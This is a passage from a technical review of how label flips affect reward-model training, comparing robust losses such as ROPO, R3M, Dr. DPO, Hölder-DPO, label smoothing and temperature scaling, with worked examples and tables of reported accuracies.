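The ramp and sigmoid losses clearly perform best, but the theory above doesn't explain why, since the plain loss would also learn the right order with enough data. The plain loss's poor results probably come from memorization. Randomly reversing the predictions of the model trained without flips, at the same rate as the labels, would give accuracies of 81.8%, 73.9%, 65.9% and 58.0%, almost exactly those of the plain loss. A network that had memorized its labels would behave similarly. Developers usually train reward models for one epoch rather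 than 100, so the gap is likely to be smaller in practice.

The unhinged loss does badly even when no labels are flipped. Because it is linear, it raises without limit the reward of any image that wins more comparisons than it loses. The researchers clipped rewards to between −20 and 20, so the digits 5 to 9 probably ended up near 20 and the digits 0 to 4 near −20. A model that separated only these two groups and guessed when both digits were in the same group would be right 77.8% of the time, which is almost exactly the accuracy they report.

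### Errors that favour one source

Real annotators may err more in one direction than the other. Nishimori and colleagues let the flip rate be ε_p when the first response is truly preferred and ε_n when the second is, and assume both rates are below one half. They claim that this asymmetric noise is equivalent to uniform flips, so symmetric losses are also robust to it. Liang and colleagues make the same claim in one sentence.

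Expanding the noisy risk for a symmetric loss shows when the claim holds. Let g be the reward of the response in the first slot minus that of the one in the second. Then

noisy risk = (1 − ε_p − ε_n) × clean risk + (ε_n − ε_p) × average of ℓ(g) + ε_p K.

The middle term is what the loss would be if the first slot always won, and it generally differs between models. It is constant only if the slots are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the two responses leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged. Then g and −g are equally likely and the average is K/2. Shuffling responses before annotators see them makes the slots exchangeable, so the claim covers an annotator who tends to pick the first response.

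The robustness result needs the same flip rate for every pair, so it does not cover the paper's own motivating case, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. In that case, the two slots in a pair stand for the two models. The proof in the appendix swaps the responses in each pair with probability one half after labelling and shows that the two average flip rates then match. But the bias follows the model, not the slot, so GPT-4's response is still preferred too often in every pair where it is the worse one.

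Suppose annotators correctly record every label that should favor GPT-4's response but flip 40% of those that should go against it. If 40% of careful readers prefer GPT-4's response in some pair, that response receives 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 64% of the recorded labels. A symmetric loss then pushes the margin to infinity in the wrong direction. For an annotator who always picks GPT-4, ε_n is 1, which breaks the paper's assumption that both rates are below one half. Such labels contain no information about which response is better, so no loss could recover the true order. The paper's experiments test only uniform flips, and the paper lists noise that varies from pair to pair as future work.

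### Between the plain and the symmetric loss

Several methods limit the gradient from contradicting labels while keeping some information about the strength of preferences. They can be compared by the ratio of the gradient size from a contradicting label to that from an agreeing label on the same pair. With many labels, the margin Δ settles where this ratio equals the ratio of agreeing to contradicting votes, which is 74/26 = 2.85 in the running example. The ratio is exp(Δ) for the plain loss and always 1 for a symmetric loss, so the margin never settles under a symmetric loss.

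Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed generalized cross-entropy for image classifiers in 2018. For preferences it becomes

(1 − σ(Δ)^k) / k,

where k lies between 0 and 1. It approaches the plain loss as k goes to 0 and equals the sigmoid loss at k = 1. A label pulls with a force of σ(Δ)^k · σ(−Δ), so the ratio is exp((1 − k)Δ), and the fitted margin is the plain loss's margin divided by 1 − k. For a pair with many labels, generalized cross-entropy therefore just stretches the margins. With k = 0.5 it doubles the margin in the running example from 1.05 to 2.09, which is close to the clean value of 2.20. But it would also double the margin if there were no flips.

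ROPO, or robust preference optimization, adds a multiple w of the sigmoid loss to the plain loss:

(4w / (1 + w)²) · [log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + wσ(−Δ)].

The factor in front keeps the strongest pull at 1. Liang and colleagues recommend w = 14. With this weight, as a label contradicts the model more strongly, its pull peaks near a margin of zero and then levels off at about a quarter of the peak. Liang and colleagues keep the plain loss partly because it gives softer probabilities, which they suggest could help avoid discrimination against minorities. The sigmoid part still dominates, and in the running example the margin settles at 3.32, which gives a predicted probability of 97% when the true probability is 90%.

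Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds an offset δ to each pair's margin and charges a penalty of λ per unit of offset:

log(1 + exp(−(Δ + δ))) + λ|δ|.

For a given margin, the best offset is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − Δ, 0).

If the margin is above log(1/λ − 1), the offset is zero and R3M is the plain loss. If the margin is lower, the offset makes up the difference, and the slope of the loss has magnitude λ. With the offset substituted back in, R3M is therefore the plain loss with the magnitude of its slope capped at λ. This loss is still unbounded, but it remains convex.

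A low cap inflates the margins of close pairs. With λ = 0.2, a label for A and a label for B push the margin equally hard in opposite directions until it reaches 1.39, so any pair with a clear majority ends up with a margin above 1.39. In the running example, the cap does not affect the fitted margin when λ is above 0.74. The table gives the margins each loss reaches with many labels per pair and a flip rate of 0.2.

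| Loss | p = 0.60 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Plain loss | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, k = 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.09 | 2.70 |
| ROPO, w = 14 | 1.48 | 3.32 | 3.76 |
| R3M, λ = 0.2 | 1.68 | 2.58 | 2.91 |
| Sigmoid loss | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so the result does not cover a constant flip rate. The theorem also provides little information about the offsets, because it sets the penalty so high that the best offset is zero for every pair, which makes the estimator identical to the plain loss.

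The experimental evidence for R3M is better. The team trained simulated robots on comparisons with three kinds of error: random mistakes on close calls, shortsighted judgements that overweight the end of a clip, and reversed labels on the clearest pairs. R3M beat the plain loss in nearly every setting. But when the team reversed the clearest quarter of the pairs, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, earned only 21% of its true-reward return with R3M, compared with 9% under the plain loss. On unaltered language data, R3M gave nonzero offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summarization pairs. Claude 3 agreed with the human label less often on these pairs, although it might also disagree more on close calls.

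### Dr. DPO and worst-case weighting

Distributionally robust methods usually consider all datasets that differ from the training data by at most a set amount, and train on the one where the model does worst. In effect, they give more weight to pairs with a high loss. This makes sense if those pairs are rare but important, but it backfires if they are mislabelled.

Distributionally robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO) does the reverse, despite its name. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, describe it as optimizing against worst-case scenarios, but their objective searches for the nearby dataset with the highest log-likelihood, on which the model does best. The resulting loss is

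−τ log(average of σ(Δ)^(1/τ)),

where τ (written β′ in the paper) controls how selective the weighting is. Each pair gets a weight proportional to σ(Δ)^(1/τ), so labels that contradict the model count for less. In the paper's toy example, a correctly labelled pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair has −1.0. With τ = 0.1 the weights are about 2 and 0. True worst-case weighting would give 0 and 2.

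At its default of τ = 1, Dr. DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of the average σ(Δ), so the model that minimizes it also minimizes the average sigmoid loss. For τ above 1, it has the same best model as generalized cross-entropy with k = 1/τ. These matches are exact when the average is taken over the whole dataset and approximate when it is taken over a batch. At the default setting, Dr. DPO therefore shares the weakness of symmetric losses that the best margin is infinite for every pair with a majority.

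True worst-case weighting of the same form, with τ = 1, turns the plain loss into the exponential loss exp(−Δ), again up to a transformation that leaves the best model unchanged. This halves the fitted margins, so the margin in the running example drops from 1.05 to 0.52, further from the clean value of 2.20.

A worst-case objective can also allow for error in each pair's preference probability. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes this approach, on the grounds that more data will not resolve the uncertainty in human preferences. If the probability could be off by up to δ in either direction, the worst case adds δ|Δ| to the pair's loss. For a hard label, this is label smoothing with α = δ whenever the model agrees with the label. Worst-case objectives of this kind shrink the margins further, as conservative DPO does.

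Some methods drop badly fitting pairs altogether, the opposite extreme from worst-case weighting. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the reward to whichever fraction 1 − ε of the pairs gives the best fit. In the running example, removing the 20 worst-fitting of the 100 labels would remove only votes for B, leaving a 74 to 6 split and a margin of 2.51. That is closer to 2.20 than the plain loss gets, but it overshoots because some of the discarded votes were genuine.

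### Hölder-DPO and finding the flips

In robust statistics, an estimator is redescending if the influence of an outlier falls to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, built Hölder-DPO to have this property. Its loss is

−(1 + γ)σ(Δ)^γ + γσ(Δ)^(1+γ),

and a label pulls with a force of γ(1 + γ) · σ(Δ)^γ · σ(−Δ)². At the default of γ = 2, this is the same for Δ and −Δ, so Hölder-DPO is itself a symmetric loss, and its best margins are infinite. At γ = 1, it is equivalent to the squared error of the predicted probability, and its best margin is the uncorrected 1.05.

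Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier alignment loss is redescending, and they list DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO as losses that are not. This seems too strong, because the weights that Wu and colleagues derive for Dr. DPO reduce a label's influence toward zero as the label contradicts the model more strongly. The forward correction that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 does the same.

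The more distinctive part of the work is a method meant to estimate the flip rate and find the flipped pairs without any clean labels. It assumes that the true model would give flipped labels almost no probability. That is plausible for clear-cut pairs but not for graded preferences. If the true preference probability p is 0.6, flipping the majority label produces a label that still has a 40% chance under the true model.

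The test used pairs of film review continuations that differed clearly in sentiment, with 40% of the labels flipped. At γ = 2, the method estimated a flip rate of 24%, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were flipped, so it found about 55% of the flips. At γ = 6, it estimated 41%, and 83% of the pairs it flagged were flipped, so it found about 86% of the flips. The best γ thus depends on the flip rate that the method is supposed to estimate.

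On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the true flip rate is unknown, the estimate was about 25%. In many of the flagged pairs the researchers inspected, both responses gave information the model should have refused to provide. Neither response in such a pair is clearly better, so the estimate probably includes close calls as well as flipped labels.

### Correct labels that look wrong

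The common objection to all these losses is that they also down-weight correct labels that are hard to learn, which may include those the model would learn most from. When a model is confidently wrong about a pair, the loss can't distinguish the correct label from a flipped one. For a label to which the model gives a 1% chance, the gradient of the plain loss is at 99% of its maximum, compared with 28% for ROPO, 4% for the sigmoid loss and 0.2% for Hölder-DPO.

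The harm from discounting labels that contradict a confident model depends on whether its confidence is justified. At a flip rate of 0.2, if people prefer one response 99% of the time, 96% of the labels for the other response are flips, and ignoring them does little harm. If people prefer one response only 60% of the time, 27% of the labels for the other are flips. A model that has learned a false rule, such as that longer responses are better, will be confident for bad reasons, and training will discount the labels that could correct it.

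DPO training starts from a favourable position because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero, where the sigmoid loss has its largest gradient. A correct label loses its influence only if training on other labels first moves its margin in the wrong direction. Starting at zero protects isolated hard pairs better than groups of them.

Bukharin and colleagues accept the trade-off. They write that treating irregular regions of the reward as outliers does not improve learning in those regions but helps elsewhere, because the model no longer distorts its other predictions to fit them. The trade-off is reasonable if average quality matters most, but poor if the hard cases are, for example, the rare prompts on which safety depends.

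The full ROPO method drops the pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues worry that this could remove important prompts, such as ones meant to reduce occupational discrimination, so they added a step to recover them. For each dropped pair, the model generates new responses. The method pairs these with the original responses, labels the originals as better, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. This restores the prompt, but the model doesn't learn what the dropped pair would have taught it, because it already agrees with the label on the new pair.

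A weighting rule could also be learned from data. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, criticize fixed rules and derive a condition the weights should meet. In the running example, labels for A would need 3.2 times the weight of labels for B to move the margin from 1.05 to 2.20. They prove that a weighting function tuned on clean labels can produce such weights under ideal conditions. Because clean labels are scarce, their practical method trains a small network to set weights that keep the model's preferences stable when a prompt is translated into Chinese and back. The proof does not cover this method, and a model that always prefers the longer response would pass the stability test.

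## Effects on reward model accuracy and calibration

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still assign probabilities that are far too close to 0 or 1, so accuracy and calibration need to be measured separately. Most of the experiments below measure only accuracy.

### Measuring order and confidence

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the response marked as better gets the higher reward. It depends only on the sign of the margin. Three other measures use the predicted probability σ(Δ):

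- Log loss is the average plain loss on held-out labels.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a response and the outcome, which is 1 if the label favours that response and 0 if not.
- Expected calibration error sorts pairs into bins by the probability the model gives to the response it favours. In each bin, it takes the gap between the average probability and the share of labels that agree with the model. It then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

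A model that predicts 50% for every pair has a log loss of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25. Calibration error is harder to interpret, because a model that is always 74% confident and right 74% of the time has a calibration error of zero even though it does not distinguish easy pairs from hard ones. Log loss and the Brier score improve when a model can make that distinction.

The table shows the measures for the running example, where A gets 74% of the recorded labels and would get 90% without flips. All four models give A the higher reward, so each is 74% accurate on recorded labels and 90% accurate on clean ones.

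| Predicted probability of A | Log loss, recorded | Brier, recorded | Calibration error, recorded | Log loss, clean | Brier, clean | Calibration error, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.644 (smoothed, α = 0.2) | 0.59 | 0.202 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.26 |
| 0.74 (plain loss) | 0.57 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.116 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 (corrected for flips) | 0.68 | 0.218 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 0.99 (overfitted) | 1.20 | 0.255 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.098 | 0.09 |

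On recorded labels, the overfitted model is right 74% of the time, but its log loss and Brier score are both worse than those from predicting 50% for every comparison. On clean labels, it has a better Brier score and calibration error than the plain model but a worse log loss, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

With unlimited data, smoothing makes a model underconfident even about the recorded labels, but it can improve the calibration of an overfitted network. Lowering the overfitted model's prediction from 0.99 to 0.90, the limit set by α = 0.1, would cut its log loss on recorded labels from 1.20 to 0.68.

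### Which labels to compare with

Flipped test labels make improvements in accuracy look smaller than they are. If flips are uniform with a rate of 0.2, accuracy on the recorded labels equals 0.2 plus 0.6 times the accuracy on clean labels. Accuracy on the recorded labels therefore cannot exceed 80%, and a five-point gain on clean labels is measured as a three-point gain.

The choice of labels can change which model appears better calibrated. On recorded labels, a model that corrects perfectly for flips looks overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.16 in the example, while the uncorrected model looks perfectly calibrated. A developer who knows the flip rate can avoid this by applying the flip formula to the corrected model's predictions before scoring them, which turns 0.90 back into 0.74. Clean preferences are the better target for a reward model that will train a policy, because the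 policy should produce responses that people prefer, not ones they mark as better by mistake.

Clean labels are scarce, so researchers often use a second judge. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested reward models on three versions of their validation data: the original labels, labels from GPT-4, and the subset of pairs on which the two agreed. The agreed subset exaggerates how one-sided preferences are, even though it looks the cleanest. Suppose the original labels favour A 74% of the time, and the second judge behaves like a careful annotator and independently picks A 90% of the time. Both labels then favour A in 66.6% of cases and B in 2.6%, so A is preferred in 96% of the agreed subset, and a model that correctly predicts 90% would look underconfident.

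The team's models also ranked differently on the three sets. Reward models trained on the recorded labels did best on the original validation set, peaking at around 4,500 steps, but their accuracy fluctuated on the other two sets. Models trained with suspicious labels reversed or smoothed were steadier on all three. The team concludes that the models trained on the recorded labels had overfitted to noise. But random flips cannot explain their lead on the original validation set, because nobody can predict such flips from the text, and learning them would not help on held-out labels. The supposed noise must follow some pattern that annotators share, which could be a common mistake or a real preference that GPT-4's judgments don't reflect.

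### Accuracy with and without smoothing

Wang, Gan and colleagues report the clearest gains from smoothing. They first train their reward model, GRAM, to generate pairs of responses without using preference labels. They then train it to identify the better response using 400,000 labelled pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. For the version with 3 billion parameters, smoothing with α = 0.1 raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, and from 82.1% to 83.6% on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The Unified-Feedback test has only 1,000 pairs, so each score on it has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and some of that gain could be luck.

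The team also varied the smoothing weight α. For the 8-billion-parameter model, RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% with α = 0.1 and was lower at smaller and larger weights. Their account of the Unified-Feedback results is inconsistent, since they describe accuracy as rising until α = 0.1 but also report a peak of 71.9% near α = 0.01. Their main results list 70.4% for α = 0.1, so the smaller weight was probably better on that dataset. The best weight therefore depends on the test, and because the team chose 0.1 knowing the RewardBench results, the reported gain on that benchmark is somewhat optimistic.

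Another comparison suggests that the cap on the margin matters. "Vanilla" label smoothing raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy only to 69.1% and 82.5%. GRAM moves the smoothing weight to the other answer letter, whereas vanilla smoothing presumably spreads it over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If so, the other letter gets almost none of it, and the target margin is about 14 instead of 2.20, which is too high to limit the model's confidence much.

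Smoothing has done worse in reward models that output a single score. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used smoothing as a baseline for its own method, with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma and no added noise. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also used smoothing as a baseline, but added noise to the training labels. The table gives accuracy without smoothing, then with it. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

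| Training data | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 400,000 pairs | 72.1 → 71.5 | 73.4 → 72.1 | 71.2 → 71.2 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 40,000 pairs | 68.8 → 68.5 | 70.3 → 68.8 | 69.1 → 71.9 | 64.5 → 61.1 |
| Li and colleagues, 20,000 pairs, 20% noise | 71.5 → 70.6 | 72.9 → 76.6 | 72.7 → 71.3 | – |
| Wang, Gan and colleagues, 3B model without the first stage | 65.3 → 66.7 | – | – | 78.8 → 80.2 |
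| Wang, Gan and colleagues, full 3B GRAM | 68.4 → 70.6 | – | – | 82.1 → 83.6 |

Smoothing lowered accuracy in seven of the ten comparisons with single-score models, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one. It raised accuracy in all four comparisons with generative models. The difference may be due to the type of model or to the effort spent on tuning. Smoothing was part of the method that Wang, Gan and colleagues proposed, and they chose its weight with a sweep, while the other two teams used it as a baseline for their own methods.

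The experiment with added noise is the most relevant to wrong labels, and it gives little support for smoothing. Smoothing raised average accuracy over the three test sets only from 72.4% to 72.8%, and the whole gain came from HHH-Alignment. The flip rate is also unclear. Li and colleagues write that they randomly assigned 20% label noise, which would be a rate of 0.2 if they reversed those labels but only 0.1 if they redrew them at random. They do not state the smoothing weight.

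A simple alternative that pushes rewards further apart did better on the same noisy data, with an average accuracy of 74.0%. It subtracts a constant from the margin before applying the plain loss, so the marked response needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. With a constant of 1, which the team used in another experiment, this loss would raise the fitted margin in the running example from 1.05 to 1.71, whereas smoothing lowers it. Accuracy under noise can evidently improve without smaller margins.

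These differences are all much smaller than the 16-point gain from using a bounded loss on MNIST with 30% of labels flipped. The MNIST network trained for 100 epochs, while GRAM trained on labelled pairs for only one.

### Smoothing only some pairs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that how much smoothing helps depends on the pair. They sorted the validation pairs by their average margin across ten reward models and asked GPT-4 to label them, to check whether a low average indicated a wrong label. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the recorded labels among the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4% where the average was near zero, and 95.6% among the 500 pairs with the highest.

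They then split the training data into tenths by the same average and trained a new model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on the next two scored about 50%. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made models trained on them much better. This improvement is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it seems, because the ten models' average prediction already disagreed with those labels. Reversing them trains the new model to match that prediction, and it would do well even if many of the original labels were honest minority preferences. GPT-4's disagreement with the labels is better evidence because it does not depend on the ten models.

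Smoothing helped most on the tenth of the data with the largest average margins, where the model trained with the plain loss had overfitted. Soft targets kept the training loss from reaching zero, and validation performance clearly improved, though the team shows this only in plots. Smoothing had almost no effect on a tenth with average margins close to zero. Both results are consistent with how smoothing affects the gradient, which it mostly rescales at small margins and changes in direction only at large ones. The tenth that benefited most also had the fewest suspicious labels, which suggests that smoothing helped by reducing overconfidence rather than by correcting for wrong labels.

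The same team's plots offer some direct evidence of overconfidence. After about 10,000 steps (two epochs) of training on the recorded labels, nearly all the predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, on both training and validation pairs. Reversing the most suspicious tenth of the labels halved that time. Removing contradictory labels thus made the model's predictions more extreme, because fewer labels kept its margins small.

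To test the reward models in use, the team trained policies against them with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and no KL penalty. Late in training, policies trained against the plain reward model, or against one whose loss required larger margins for stronger preferences, moved away from the reference model quickly and erratically. Policies trained against reward models with reversed or smoothed labels moved away at a steady rate. The smoothed model also used the margin requirement, and its labels were smoothed only for pairs with a negative average. Since the margin requirement alone did not stabilize training, reversing or smoothing the suspicious labels probably did. But the reward models also had different score ranges, and with no KL penalty to weigh the rewards against, the experiment cannot show whether the steadier training came from better rewards or smaller ones.

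### Overconfidence on a new kind of label

Smoothing can change log loss much more than it changes accuracy. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for generated music. An AI judge, Qwen3-Omni, labelled about 110,000 pairs of clips, and 31 people labelled about 4,000 more. The reward model was trained on the AI labels first, then on the human labels. The test set had 500 human-labelled pairs, each with one label for musicality and one for how well the music followed the instructions.

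Without smoothing, the team trained the model on the AI labels until it converged, after about 14,000 steps. Its accuracy on the human labels was 71.0% for musicality and 71.8% for following instructions, but its log loss on them could exceed 1.2, well above the 0.69 from assigning 50% to each answer. A model with 71% accuracy and equal confidence in every answer would have to be about 98% confident to reach a loss of 1.2. Annotators who relabelled the test pairs agreed with the original labels only 75% of the time, so such confidence was unjustified. Log loss on held-out AI labels stayed stable throughout training, so testing only on AI labels would not have revealed the problem.

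The team then smoothed the AI labels with a weight of 0.2 spread over both responses, which is α = 0.1 in the notation used here. A smoothed model trained on all the AI labels had a log loss of 0.56 and an accuracy of 72.0%, averaged over the two kinds of label. Giving the model's preferred response a probability of 72% in every pair would result in a log loss of 0.59, so the model's confidence was somewhat informative about which of its answers were right.

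Smoothing in the first stage also seemed to help after the second:

| Training | Musicality | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| AI labels without smoothing, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| AI labels with smoothing, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

The gains from smoothing amount to 13 and 15 of the 500 test pairs, and may come partly from shorter training. The team trained on smoothed labels for 1.5 epochs, while 14,000 steps at the paper's batch size is at least six epochs. With smoothing, accuracy on this test set stayed within about a point of 75.3% between 2,000 and 20,000 steps, so the stopping point mattered less. On another test set, Music Arena, accuracy began to decline after about 6,000 steps even with smoothing.

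Adding labels from a second AI judge worked about as well as smoothing. Average accuracy on the human test set was 75.6% with smoothed Qwen labels, 76.8% with unsmoothed labels from Qwen and Gemini, and 77.5% with both changes. Ma and colleagues still consider smoothing more reliable, because mixing label sources gave uneven results across the other benchmarks.

The experiment provides little evidence about random label flips. Qwen gave the same answer about 94% of the time when asked twice, so where its labels were wrong by human standards, they were probably wrong consistently. Smoothing limited the reward model's confidence in these errors but did not correct them.

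### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling also reduces overconfidence and takes less compute. After training, a developer divides every margin by one positive constant, the temperature, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out labels. This preserves the sign of every margin and the ranking of responses, so pairwise accuracy and best-of-n selections stay the same. For the overfitted model in the first table, a temperature of 4.4 reduces the margin from 4.60 to 1.05. This lowers the model's prediction from 0.99 to 0.74 and its log loss on recorded labels from 1.20 to 0.57.

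Temperature scaling is a useful control for any claim that a new loss improves calibration. If a smoothed model's advantage in log loss over an unsmoothed one disappears once each is scaled with its own temperature, smoothing has only shrunk the margins. Ma and colleagues compare log losses without this control, and temperature scaling could produce most of the improvement they report. If their unsmoothed model was equally confident about every pair, temperature scaling alone would lower its log loss from 1.2 to 0.60, close to the smoothed model's 0.56.

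However, temperature scaling cannot replace a correction for flips. Fitting the temperature to recorded labels calibrates the model toward the noisy probability of 0.74. Fitting it to clean labels could stretch a plain model's margins, and a temperature of 0.48 would restore the running example's margin from 1.05 to 2.20. But the same temperature would give margins of 0.51 and 2.83 to pairs with p = 0.60 and p = 0.99, whose correct margins are 0.41 and 4.60. No single temperature can correct all of these margins, because flips compress large margins more than small ones.

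### Confidence as a guide to errors

Some uses of a reward model depend on which predictions it is most confident about. For example, a developer might accept its confident comparisons and send the rest to human annotators. Temperature scaling doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, but label smoothing can make the ranking worse. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that differed only in the smoothing weight and measured how many errors remained when they accepted only the most confident predictions.

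One test combined ordinary photographs with sketches, which the networks had not seen in training, and accepted only the most confident tenth of the predictions. Without smoothing, 168 of the 9,088 accepted predictions were wrong. A smoothing weight of 0.1 raised the number to 470, and a weight of 0.3 raised it to 905, with most of the extra errors on sketches, although smoothing improved accuracy over the full set of images. A better-calibrated model could still make these extra confident errors, because calibration concerns average confidence and not the order of individual predictions.

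Xia and colleagues trace the problem to the gradient, and their argument also applies to comparisons. Let c be the share of labels for a pair that agree with the model's current choice. Compared with the plain loss, smoothing adds an average gradient term of α(2c − 1) that pulls the margin towards zero. With α = 0.1, this term is 0.08 when 90% of labels agree with the model and 0.02 when 60% do. When only 40% agree, the model ranks the pair wrongly, the term is −0.02, and smoothing helps to sustain the mistaken margin. Smoothing therefore reduces the model's confidence more on pairs it ranks correctly than on pairs it ranks wrongly.

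A model that fitted every pair perfectly would avoid this, because smoothing preserves the order of the fitted probabilities. The harm comes from pairs that the model fits badly. For a reward model, these would include pairs with unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The main experiments by Xia and colleagues use images, so the size of the effect on preference data remains to be measured.

Their remedy does not transfer to reward models. It centres a classifier's raw scores on zero, divides them by their overall size, and uses the largest result as the measure of confidence. This restores most of the lost performance when there are many classes. With two responses whose scores differ by Δ, the centred scores are Δ/2 and −Δ/2. Dividing them by their overall size cancels the margin, so every pair gets the same confidence.

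## What a smaller reward scale does to policy training

Multiplying every reward by the same number has the same effect on policy training as adjusting the KL coefficient β. For some losses, label smoothing does only this. With the logistic loss, it shrinks large reward gaps by a larger factor than small ones, so adjusting β alone cannot reproduce its effect.

### A constant factor and the KL coefficient

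The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, since both turn the exponent into cr/β. In the running example with flips, the plain loss gives a margin of 1.05, which at β = 0.1 raises the odds of A over B about 35,000-fold relative to the reference model. Smoothing with α = 0.2 cuts the margin to 0.59 and the factor to about 375. Lowering β to 0.057 restores the original factor for this pair.

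A reward model with smaller rewards therefore acts like a stronger KL penalty. As a policy moves away from the reference model, its true quality usually rises and then falls, because training increasingly exploits errors in the reward model. Smaller rewards keep the policy closer to the reference model, which helps if the KL coefficient β was too low and hurts if it was too high. The reward model is no better in either case, but the effect is easy to mistake for robustness.

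*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that when the policy responds strongly to rewards, a small reward gap between two responses can shift a lot of probability, so policy training magnifies errors that looked minor in the reward model. At β = 0.1, a reward error of 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of about 150. Halving all rewards reduces that factor to about 12, but it weakens the effect of correct reward differences in the same way.

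Some training methods ignore a constant factor altogether. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Some implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO) subtract the mean reward m and divide by the standard deviation s, and a factor c then cancels:

(cr − cm) / (cs) = (r − m) / s.

Standardizing rewards fully cancels the smaller scale only if the code does it before adding the KL penalty. Methods that standardize rewards separately for each prompt also cancel scale factors that differ between prompts.

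The argument also applies to DPO. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that minimizing a loss of this kind directly over policies gives the same policy as fitting a reward with that loss and then finding the best policy for that reward. The proof concerns exact minima, which real training may not reach.

### When smoothing is only a change of scale

Flips shrink all the margins fitted with the squared loss (Δ − ½)² by the same factor, even when each response must have a single reward. Tang and colleagues note that if both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution, the best-fitting reward of a response is its average probability of beating another response, plus a constant. Uniform flips at rate ε turn each probability p into (1 − 2ε)p + ε. The average probabilities change in the same way, and the constants cancel when one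 reward is subtracted from another, so every reward difference shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 0.2, a difference of 0.40 becomes 0.24.

The result holds even when no reward fits every pair. Least-squares fits are linear in their targets, so multiplying every target by 1 − 2ε multiplies the fitted differences by the same factor, whichever pairs the dataset contains. The model only needs to be able to represent scaled-down versions of its rewards, which a network with a linear output layer can do. With limited data, flipped labels also add random error, which rescaling can't remove.

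Smoothing the squared loss has the same effect, even on a single label:

(1 − α)(Δ − ½)² + α(Δ + ½)² = (Δ − ½(1 − 2α))² + α(1 − α).

Smoothing lowers the target margin from ½ to ½(1 − 2α) and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. In IPO, where Δ is β times a difference in log-ratios, this is equivalent to dividing β by 1 − 2α and adjusting the learning rate. Smoothing with α = 0.1 is the same as raising β by 25%, so a developer who already tunes β gains nothing from smoothing.

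The logistic loss behaves similarly at small margins. Tang and colleagues show that near a margin of zero, any smooth loss f acts like a squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is 0.5 for the plain loss and 0.25/(0.5 − α) for the smoothed loss. With α = 0.1, the smoothed ratio is 0.625, again 25% higher. Smoothing can therefore have a different effect from changing β only where margins are large.

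### Uneven compression

The table illustrates the difference at large margins, using four prompts with two responses each. It shows how smoothing with α = 0.1 changes the fitted reward gaps and how much the policy raises the odds of the better response. The true gaps between the responses are 1, 2, 4 and 6, no labels are flipped, and each pair has many labels. In the last column, β is lowered just enough to restore the original odds for the gap of 2.

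| True gap | Fitted gap, α = 0.1 | Share of gap kept | Odds factor, true rewards, β = 1 | Odds factor, smoothed, β = 1 | Odds factor, smoothed, β = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 78% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 71% | 7.4 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 51% | 55 | 7.7 | 18 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 36% | 403 | 8.8 | 22 |

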